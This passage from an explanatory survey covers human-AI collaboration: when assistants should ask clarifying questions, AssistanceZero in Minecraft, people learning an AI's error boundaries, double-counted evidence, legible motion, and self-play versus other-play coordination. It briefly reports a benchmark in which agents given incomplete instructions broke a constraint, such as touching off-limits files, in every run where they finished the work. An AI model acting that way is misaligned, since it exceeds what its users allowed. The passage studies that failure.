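where y runs over the possible answers and b_y is the AI's belief after hearing y. The AI asks the best question if its value exceeds its cost. After one work shirt, for instance, V(b) is 0.46 and a full answer would raise it to 1, so the question is worth 0.54 and costs 0.2. A question is worth nothing if the AI would do the same whatever the answer, however much it might learn about the person.

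These formulas cover only one question at a time, so they can miss the value of asking several. Suppose the AI must order one taxi for two travellers if they arrive on the same flight, and two taxis otherwise. Each traveller is equally likely to be on either of two flights and knows only their own. Asking one traveller leaves the chance of a shared flight at 50%, so the formula gives that question a value of zero. With the same points as before, however, asking both earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while guessing earns 0 on average. An exact solution would plan the whole sequence of questions, waits and actions. This is the POMDP from the earlier sections, and it is just as hard to solve here.

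Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the beliefs and the likely answers, and compared the value-of-information rule with simpler ones, such as asking until the model's reported confidence reaches a threshold. One test was a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10, so a single confidence threshold could not suit both. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information rule scored 5.01 and the best tuned alternative scored 3.65.

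The rule did worse when the penalty for asking was high. It scored 1.38 against 2.28 at a penalty of 0.10, and −0.96 at 0.20, where never asking would have scored 0. With accurate estimates, the rule could not do worse on average than never asking, because the AI would ask only when that raised its expected score. The language model must therefore have overestimated how much the answers would help.

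*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of acting first and being corrected. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which a language model keeps a short, weighted list of things the user might mean. In a simulated kitchen where users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering task where users could correct wrong answers, the new agent needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods compared.

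Ordinary reasoning models also asked fewer questions when they were given more time to think. They seem to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to the question they assume the user is asking. All the users in these tests were language models, so we still don't know how much unnecessary questions would annoy real people.

### How language-model agents ask in practice

Agents that don't calculate the value of a question ask rarely, and often about the wrong things. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five recent language models, each with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. They used 48 computer tasks, each with full instructions and in six versions with something vague or missing. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions and in 12.5% when the instructions left out the goal.

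When the instructions left out the constraints, such as which files were off limits, agents still finished the work in 77.5% of runs, but they broke a rule in every one of those runs. They could have avoided this only by asking or by being unusually cautious. Yet in three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the tasks with incomplete instructions, and in the fourth they asked in 26.6%.

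The agents received no answers to their questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by substituting results from runs with full instructions. The success rate would have risen by 24 percentage points when goals were missing but by only 3 when constraints were missing, because agents so rarely asked about constraints. An AI that uses a value-of-information rule could easily fail to ask about them too. If none of the possibilities it considers includes the missing constraint, it will see no value in asking about it.

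This kind of failure can be hard to notice. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write long reports. They collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had rephrased a request after seeing the first answer. In 176 of them, the final request contained information missing from the first, most often about scope. When Wen and colleagues removed such information from test questions, the agents tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training. The reports then met the original need less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so checking only the sources would not have revealed the problem.

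The timing of a question also matters, because an agent that carries on working builds on its guesses. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. They supplied that information at different points in a run and measured how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. In short tasks with software tools, the results were:

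| When the agent learned it | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Waiting therefore does much more harm in these tasks than in the packing example, where the AI did nothing in the meantime. The pattern was weaker elsewhere. In code repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, and the longest office tasks were so hard that timing had little visible effect.

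Gulati and colleagues then let three models from late 2025 ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first two typically asked 43% and 50% of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal. Claude still succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% of sessions against 3%), so asking more often is not enough. The quality of the questions may explain part of the gap. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any. The most common fault across all models was packing several questions into one.

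Prompting alone does not seem to fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. They instead train a model with two rewards, one for each reply that makes the correct answer more probable and one for asking only when a request is ambiguous. *CLEAT* (2026) shows why the second reward is needed. It found that methods that asked about vague instructions equally often still differed a good deal in how well they recognised which instructions were vague.

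It also matters whether the person can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions about software tasks, with rewards for relevant questions that the user can answer. It matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. The shop owner could say how many times a customer should pay, but probably not whether the payment service recognises repeated requests.

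### A building assistant with 10^400 possible goals

The methods described so far work with a short list of possible goals. In the Minecraft building game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, the list would have more than 10^400 entries. A person builds a house from a plan that only they can see, in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions that each hold either air or one of nine kinds of block. The assistant can place a block, break one, move or do nothing, but it cannot ask about the plan.

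The pair gains 1 point for every correct change and loses 1 for every wrong one, whoever makes it. A block that has probability b of being right therefore earns 2b − 1 on average, like the hotel booking. But the assistant also learns something from placing the block, because the person may break it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. The assistant's partner in training was a program that imitated people. Most versions of the assistant contributed almost nothing. Working alone, the program completed 71% of a house and placed or broke 200 blocks. With the best PPO assistant, it completed 74% and placed or broke 191.

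Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the assistant's learning not to place blocks to noise in the reward. The reward is shared, so it also depends on the partner's actions, and even a sensible guess about a block is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing blocks tends to lose points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but it could also teach an assistant to keep the person from building.

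Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks will earn points, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its neural network reads the history of the game and has four outputs, or heads:

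- the policy head suggests actions for the assistant;
- the value head estimates the reward still to come;
- the goal head gives, for every position in the grid, the probability of each type of block;
- the human-action head gives the probability of each action that the person might take next.

The last two are a partner model. Before each action, the assistant runs many short simulations. In each one it picks an action that looks promising or that it has seldom tried, draws a human action from the fourth head, and works out the new state of the world. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

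R̂ = Σ_θ P(θ | h′) r(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where h′ is the history including the simulated actions. This continues until the simulation reaches a situation it has not tried before, where the value head estimates the rest. The assistant favours the actions that the simulations visited most.

The goal head makes a new prediction after every simulated human action. The search can therefore account for what the person's next moves are likely to reveal, which can make waiting worthwhile.

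In training, the policy head learns to match the results of the search, and the other heads learn from the actual rewards, house and partner moves in the game. With the same imitating partner as before, the pair completed 80% of the house and the partner needed only 158 actions. The assistant did equally well when it played without the search, so the search is useful mainly for training.

### Imitation, planning or both

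An assistant trained with a simulated partner is useful only if real people behave somewhat like that partner. Researchers have trained AI agents with partners that imitate humans since at least 2019. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models of three kinds. Two were planners, trained with PPO or AlphaZero to build the house as well as possible. Three were trained to imitate people, using recordings of five people building a total of 18 houses, half of them with a human helper. The last three combined planning with imitation by searching for good moves but favouring those to which the imitation model assigned a high probability.

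The table shows the two planners and the best model from each of the other kinds. Prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gave higher probability to what people did when they built alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | Share of house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
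| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planners built far faster than real people and did things that people rarely do. The imitators predicted single actions best, but their small errors added up, and they fell well behind real people. The combined model predicted single actions nearly as accurately as the imitators and built at about the same speed as real people.

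Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with combined models did best, and those trained with planners did worst. The PPO planner approximates the Boltzmann rule, so this result is evidence against relying on the rule alone in long tasks.

With the combined model as the partner, AssistanceZero reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. Two assistants trained by imitation hardly helped. One predicted the partner's next action and took it when confident, much as code-completion tools do. This is of limited use when the partner is about to take that action anyway, and the partner still needed 240 actions. The other assistant had also learned from recordings of a human helper, and the partner needed 241.

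Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an experienced human player, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it learned from corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the player broke one.

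The players had no information about how the assistant worked, so an AI that models the person can help even when nobody has taught the person to model the AI. They may have formed expectations about the assistant as they played, but the study did not measure this. The study also made it easy for players to know what they wanted, because they could see the finished house throughout. People who order software or plan a trip often discover what they want along the way.

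### When the model of the person is wrong

An AI with a wrong model of the human tends to become confident in the wrong goal. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 paper on inferring rewards, describes someone who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a much larger one is too far away to notice. An AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equally good. In the paper's simulations, such wrong assumptions harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself. An AI that knew how the person was irrational could still infer what they wanted, sometimes more easily than with a rational person.

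The Boltzmann rule treats errors as random, but people often make the same error repeatedly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), by Laidlaw and Dragan, instead assigns probabilities to whole policies, so that an AI that has seen a person make a mistake expects to see it again. In their experiments, this predicted people's behaviour better than the Boltzmann rule did. The ordinary rule is still safer than assuming that people never err. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference with the Boltzmann rule tolerates many kinds of wrong assumption about the person, while inference that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates none.

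How accurate the human model has to be depends on the kind of error it contains. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under mild assumptions about human behaviour, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Improving the model then steadily lowers the maximum error in the reward. Without such assumptions, a more accurate model may not improve the inferred reward, as Milli and Dragan's example showed.

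The simplest way for a designer to detect a wrong model is to check whether people often take actions to which the model gave a very low probability, as they did with the planners in Minecraft. Good predictions don't guarantee good inferences, so the designer can also compare the AI's confidence with how often it is right about the goal. Dong and colleagues did this for their language models, whose stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. Once the assistant is in use, the clearest signs of a wrong model are that people keep making the same correction, or that they do more work with the assistant than without it.

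## Helping the person predict the AI

A person who works with an AI has to predict it too, and often what matters most is whether its next answer will be right. Suppose an accountant and an AI are classifying invoices, half of them typed and half handwritten. The AI is right on 90% of the typed invoices and 50% of the handwritten ones. The accountant is right on 75% of both, and decides each time whether to use the AI's answer. The options give these results:

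- **Never use the AI's answer:** 75% right.
- **Always use it:** 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.
- **Use it for typed invoices only:** 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75% = 82.5%.

An accountant who knew only the AI's overall accuracy, 70%, would never use it and would miss the extra 7.5 points. One who confused which kind of invoice to use the AI for would get 62.5% right, compared with 75% working alone. If the accountant correctly decides whether to use the AI's answer with probability x for either kind of invoice, the pair gets 62.5% + 20% × x of the invoices right. Delegating therefore beats working alone only if x is above 62.5%.

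### Error boundaries that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that always found the correct answer but earned them nothing.

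The game randomly sets what counts as defective, so players can learn when Marvin errs but not how to judge the objects themselves. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting Marvin's judgment earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A player who knew the error boundary would average 3.2 cents.

In one game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles. One player learned to distrust it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The player took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter.

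Players scored higher when a single rule described the errors, such as "red squares", than when there were two, such as "red squares and small circles". They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Players still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never about any others. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, only about half of the players chose the best action, and practice barely helped. Each condition had 25 players. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, so other people may find such error patterns even harder to learn.

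Errors can also seem random because the person can't see what causes them. If the AI misreads every invoice from one scanner, an accountant who doesn't know which scanner produced which invoice won't see the pattern.

### When a more accurate AI is a worse partner

An update to an AI can make what a person has learned about it out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 rounds. Scores improved for players whose updated version made no new errors. For example, it might have been wrong about all blue squares before the update and only about small blue squares after it. Other players got a version that was wrong about some objects the AI used to judge correctly, and they scored lower than players whose AI never changed.

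The same could happen with the invoices. Suppose an update lowers the AI's accuracy on typed invoices to 60% and raises it on handwritten ones to 95%. Its overall accuracy rises from 70% to 77.5%, but an accountant who still uses it only for typed invoices is now right on 67.5% of all invoices instead of 82.5%. An accountant who learned to use it only for handwritten invoices would reach 85%, so the update is worth having if the accountant has time to relearn.

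Ordinary training does nothing to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model on 200 examples to predict deaths in hospital, then trained another on 5,000. The second was better overall, with an area under the ROC curve (a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups) of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the first. Yet it was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Penalizing new errors during training raised that share, and up to a point did so with little loss of accuracy.

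Even without updates, the most accurate AI may not be the most useful. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and solving the problem takes off 0.5 for the effort. If the person never makes a mistake, solving the problem earns 0.5. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, so the person should accept it only if p is at least 0.75.

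Suppose two AIs report their confidence accurately. One is 74% sure of every answer, so the person solves every problem and the pair averages 0.5. The other is certain of its answers to 40% of the problems and 50% sure of the rest. Its accuracy is only 70%, but the person can accept the certain answers and solve the other problems, so the pair averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

This was harder to use in training. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximize the team's expected score, calculated from each model's own probabilities, and that score usually rose. But the score based on whether answers were right fell on all four real data sets, which covered loans, credit risk, repeat offending and deaths in hospital. The tests used simulated people. The example shows that accuracy can be the wrong target, but the experiments did not produce a reliably better one.

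### Learning about an AI that does many tasks

Those studies gave each person an AI that did one job. People now use the same assistant for different tasks, and it may be much better at some than at others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to do three tasks with what appeared to be one AI. Its prepared answers were right 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and people saw the correct answer in every round, which doesn't happen in many real jobs. In each round, people chose whether to answer themselves or use the AI, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

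Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy carried over from one task to the next. If a person's final estimate in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next was about 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone who doesn't know how an AI's abilities vary can reasonably take success at one task as some evidence about another. In this experiment, though, that inference misled people because the AI's success rates on the grammar and picture tasks were very different. People also used the AI more when they thought it was accurate, and less when they were confident in themselves.

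Within each task, the estimates changed about half as much as Bayes' rule would require. The calculation treats a person's starting estimate p₀ as if it came from S earlier answers. After c right and f wrong answers, the estimate should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f).

Suppose someone starts by estimating the AI's accuracy at 70% and S is 10. One wrong answer should lower the estimate to 7/11, or about 64%, a drop of 6 points, but a typical drop in the experiment would have been about 3 points. Ten rounds are too few for even a perfect Bayesian to correct a strong expectation. After three right answers and seven wrong ones, one with this starting point would still estimate the AI's accuracy at 50%, when it is really 30%.

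People's estimates changed, on average, by half as much as Bayes' rule required, but this average came mostly from a mixture of unchanged estimates and fairly large changes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67% of the estimates did not change at all. Those that did change moved about 95% as much as Bayes' rule required. The 95% figure excludes the unchanged estimates, so it doesn't show that people are nearly perfect learners.

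A person can learn from an AI's result and still report the same estimate. With S at 10, someone who thinks the AI is right 90% of the time should move to 91% after another right answer, but someone who answers in round numbers will say 90% again. Biswas and colleagues found that estimates were more likely to change when the AI's result was more surprising. Rounding would explain this, but so would people paying attention only to surprises. A running count, such as "8 of 10 right in this task", would help with either problem, though the experiment did not test one.

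### Counting the same evidence twice

A person needs to know whether an AI's answer rests on the same evidence as their own, as well as how often the AI is right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a physician who doesn't realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of the key test results, and so counts them twice. According to *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, WebWire's copy of a November 2026 MIT press release on a study of this problem, an AI can make a person's decisions worse if the person doesn't realise that it is telling them something they already know.

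The underlying paper is by largely the same team: Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model each partner's evidence as a set of equally informative clues about a yes-or-no question. If a person gives the clues weights w₁, w₂ and so on, their accuracy equals that of someone who weighs

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

clues equally. Suppose the person has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which the person already has. The result depends on how the person combines them:

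- **Without the AI:** 10 clues.
- **Counting every clue once:** 11 clues.
- **Adding the AI's evidence as if it were all new:** six clues count once, the four shared ones count twice and the new one counts once. This gives (6 + 8 + 1)² / (6 + 16 + 1) = 225/23, or about 9.8 clues.
- **Doing the same but giving the AI's evidence a quarter of the weight:** about 10.3 clues.

The person who takes the AI's evidence at full weight would have done slightly better without it. Trusting the AI too little can therefore make up for not noticing the overlap. The press release's claim that a more capable AI does more harm is true in the model only up to a point. An AI with ten clues, eight of them shared, would bring the person up to about 11.1, because the other two clues are new.

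A person who gives the AI's evidence a weight t and ignores its overlap with their own evidence can end up worse off only if they share more than a fraction 1 − t/2 of the AI's clues. At full weight (t = 1), they would have to share more than half.

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024, and then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. The share of right answers rose from 61% to 82% after people saw the AI's response.

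The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double counting to leave these people worse off. Across subjects, it ranged from about 20% in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. The data showed that people did not completely ignore the overlap, but not how well they allowed for it. Harm from repeated information is therefore a prediction of the model that the experiment did not observe.

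In the experiment, people trusted the AI too little, giving its information about 28% of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone was right 88% of the time, while people using it were right 85% of the time. When the two disagreed, people went with GPT-4o's answer in 70% of cases. A simulated rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right went with GPT-4o's in 92% of cases and raised the pair's accuracy to 88%. With Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the real people. The rule used only the person's confidence and Llama's accuracy on each question, while people could also read Llama's reasoning and notice when it was poor.

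An AI can also add much more value than its accuracy alone suggests. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease that doctors treat only if its probability is high enough. Suppose 1% of patients have it, the treatment threshold is 50%, and the doctor and the AI each have independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 20. Either piece of evidence alone raises the probability to only 17%, which is too low to treat, but together they raise it to 80%.

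### Moving so that the goal is easy to guess

When an AI acts alongside a person, the person may need to know what it is about to do. In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa studied this problem in robots and called a movement legible if someone watching can guess its goal early and with confidence. Legibility differs from efficiency and from predictability, which means moving as someone who already knows the goal would expect.

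Suppose a robot's hand is 25 centimetres from each of two cups, which stand 14 centimetres apart. The person watching thinks the robot is equally likely to want either cup and expects it to take short routes, with each extra centimetre dividing a route's probability by e. If the hand moves 5 centimetres straight towards the left cup, the person gives that cup a probability of 0.72. If it first moves 5 centimetres directly to the left, the probability is 0.94, because this would be a very odd way to reach the right cup, but the full movement is about 29 centimetres long instead of 25. Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

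An AI that moves legibly informs the person, much as the pedagogic person informs the AI by their choice of balloons. The detour is worthwhile if the person can use the information. In an example from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, a person and an AI have to put out a fire with a hydrant and an extinguisher. Each must fetch one, and they can't talk. If the AI expects the person to take the nearest tool, the hydrant, it has to go a long way round for the extinguisher. But if the person watches where the AI is going, the AI can head for the hydrant and the person will fetch the extinguisher, which is quicker for the pair.

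The paper also describes how to train an AI so that its goal is easier to infer from its movements. The researchers first trained a model to imitate how people move on a grid. They then assumed that a person watching the AI expects it to move as people do and updates their belief about its goal by Bayes' rule. In training, the AI gets a bonus that increases with the probability this imagined observer gives to its true goal.

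In the final experiment, a person and an AI moved around an 8 × 8 grid where each could reach two goals, such as a star and a triangle. They scored only if both reached the same kind of goal. An AI that modelled both how people behave and what they would infer about its goal did significantly better with real people than one that modelled only their behaviour. It also outperformed an AI trained with copies of itself and two trained with many kinds of artificial partners.

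### Showing people what the AI thinks they want

An AI can also display what it believes. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this with 279 people. Each person walked to one of four stations while an AI tried to infer the destination from their movements and bring the right tool. The pair did better if they needed fewer steps. Whenever the person moved away from a station, the AI multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. It moved only in directions that suited all the most likely stations until one station's probability passed 95%, then committed to that station.

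One group never saw which stations the AI had not yet ruled out, another saw them all the time, and a third could see them by pressing a button. The three groups needed almost the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and about the same time. Their satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly either.

The evidence that the display improved how the collaboration felt comes from comments people wrote afterwards. Among people without the display, 36% said the AI's behaviour was confusing, while 49% of those who always saw the display described deliberately trying to influence the AI. This is much weaker evidence than the ratings would have been, because ChatGPT sorted the comments into themes and one of the researchers checked the result.

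Amitai and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload people, but the groups reported similar mental effort. More likely, the display told people little they could use. They could already see the AI move, and most people in every group worked out that it followed their direction. Even without the display, 40% said they tried to signal their station early. Everyone also played each layout three times, so they could find a good route by trial and error. Each person knew which station to go to, whatever the AI believed. In the star-and-triangle game, by contrast, a person who misread the AI could go to the wrong goal, and the pair would score nothing.

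## Preparing an AI for partners it has never met

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a billion steps of a cooking game, which would take more than six years of nonstop play at human speed. No person will practise with an agent for that long, so designers train it with artificial partners and hope that what it learns carries over to people.

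The simplest artificial partner for training an agent is a copy of the agent itself. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. In cooperative tasks, it tends to produce agents that excel with their copies but do badly with everyone else.

### Practising with a copy

Suppose that an agent and a partner walk towards each other in a corridor. They pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and otherwise they collide:

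| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

If the agent keeps left with probability p, it earns p² + (1 − p)² on average with a copy of itself. This is lowest at p = 0.5 and rises in both directions, so training turns any slight initial lean to one side into always keeping to that side, and the agent ends up with a perfect score. But the side depends on chance, so two agents from separate training runs collide half the time. If a task involves ten such choices, each settled by chance, two agents will agree on all ten only once in 1,024 pairings.

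The agent also never learns to adjust, because the copy it trains with never keeps to the other side. It will collide every time with a person who does.

Wrongly assuming that a human will play optimally does less harm in competitive games than in cooperative ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the human's best reply and expects 3 points, but it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for 8 points, which requires the human to pick the best move too. The human makes a mistake, and both get 1.

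Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version of Overcooked that most later studies use. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. One kitchen, Coordination Ring, is another form of the corridor game. The cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, but they block each other if they go opposite ways. Self-play agents usually expected one direction for each part of the job, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one, and waited for the person to deliver a soup from it while the person was filling the other.

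### Practising with an imitated person

Carroll and colleagues gave the agent a more human partner. They recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen and trained a program on half of the data to imitate the players. The agent then practised with this program.

Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with the imitator scored significantly higher than the self-play agent. It also beat an agent from population-based training, in which several agents practise together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The advantage was smaller than in simulations, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents, for instance by keeping out of their way.

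The agent benefited even from an imitator that was not very accurate, but accuracy mattered more when the agent planned its moves with a search algorithm. A planner did well when it had an exact model of its simulated partner, but it got stuck in loops when it relied on the imitator while its partner followed a model trained on the other half of the data.

Carroll and colleagues concluded that agents need to learn about people to cooperate with them. However, the imitator behaves more randomly than a copy of the agent, so the agent may have benefited from practising in a wider range of situations rather than from the imitator's resemblance to a person. The researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

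### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, kept the copies but stopped the agent from relying on arbitrary choices. Their method, other-play, maximises

J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where J is the pair's expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two partners' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the corridor, φ swaps the partner's left and right half of the time. Whatever p is, the agent now earns 0.5 on average, so it gains nothing by favouring a side.

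Other-play becomes useful when there is a safer option. Suppose the partners can also stop and take turns to pass, which earns 0.8 if both do it. An agent trained with self-play ignores this option because it can earn 1 with a copy of itself by keeping to one side. An agent trained with other-play chooses it, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents on games like this, with two equal conventions and a safe fallback.

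Hu and colleagues tested other-play in the card game Hanabi, in which two players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, numbered from 1 to 5. Players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use up a hint to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game, and the maximum score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each player during training.

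Researchers trained 12 agents with each method and compared how well each agent played with a copy of itself and with the other 11. Some agents also practised predicting which of their own cards they could play or discard.

| Training | Score with a copy | Score with a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
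| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play made such codes rarer but did not eliminate them, because a code such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" still works when the colours are shuffled.

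Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. Both agents played the same 20 decks, and the other-play agent did better on 15 and worse on three. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of its own kind, so doing well with unfamiliar AI agents does not guarantee doing well with people.

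The other-play agent had no human data and no model of a person, which counts against the view that an agent needs such a model. But the designer has to tell it which features of the game are interchangeable, and features that are interchangeable under the rules may not be interchangeable to people. In a country where nearly everyone keeps left, an agent that knew this would earn almost 1 in the corridor, while the other-play agent would still stop and earn 0.8.

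### Practising with many different partners

Strouse and colleagues tested the rival explanation more directly. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then trains with all 96 saved versions as fixed partners.

In the corridor, about half of the fully trained partners keep left and half keep right. The new agent can do well only by watching its partner and adjusting. If it meets the same partner ten times, it can guess the first time and then copy the partner's choice, for an average of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 points. A self-play agent would earn either 10 or 0, an average of 5.

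The new agent did much better when its practice partners included untrained and half-trained ones. When it was then paired with a program that imitated people, the two delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had practised without those partners. When it was paired with a partner that acted at random, they delivered 8.6 soups with that practice and 1.0 without it. Adding more practice partners helped up to about 32 agents, after which the gains levelled off.

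In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

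An agent that had practised with varied partners outperformed one that had practised with a model imitating humans, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. The result is weaker evidence that human data are useless, because the imitating model had learned from only half the data from five recorded games per kitchen, and a better model might have been a better practice partner.

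The method also assumes that everyone wants what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who only wants to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent still adds onions, which makes the soup worthless. In the Minecraft game where only the person knew the plan, AssistanceZero did best when it trained with partners that combined planning with imitation of real people. Human data therefore seem more useful when the agent has to infer a goal than when it only has to coordinate.

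Another approach is to deliberately look for varied conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way outscored an expert human partner when 25 people played with it in Coordination Ring (p = 0.045).

### High scores without cooperation

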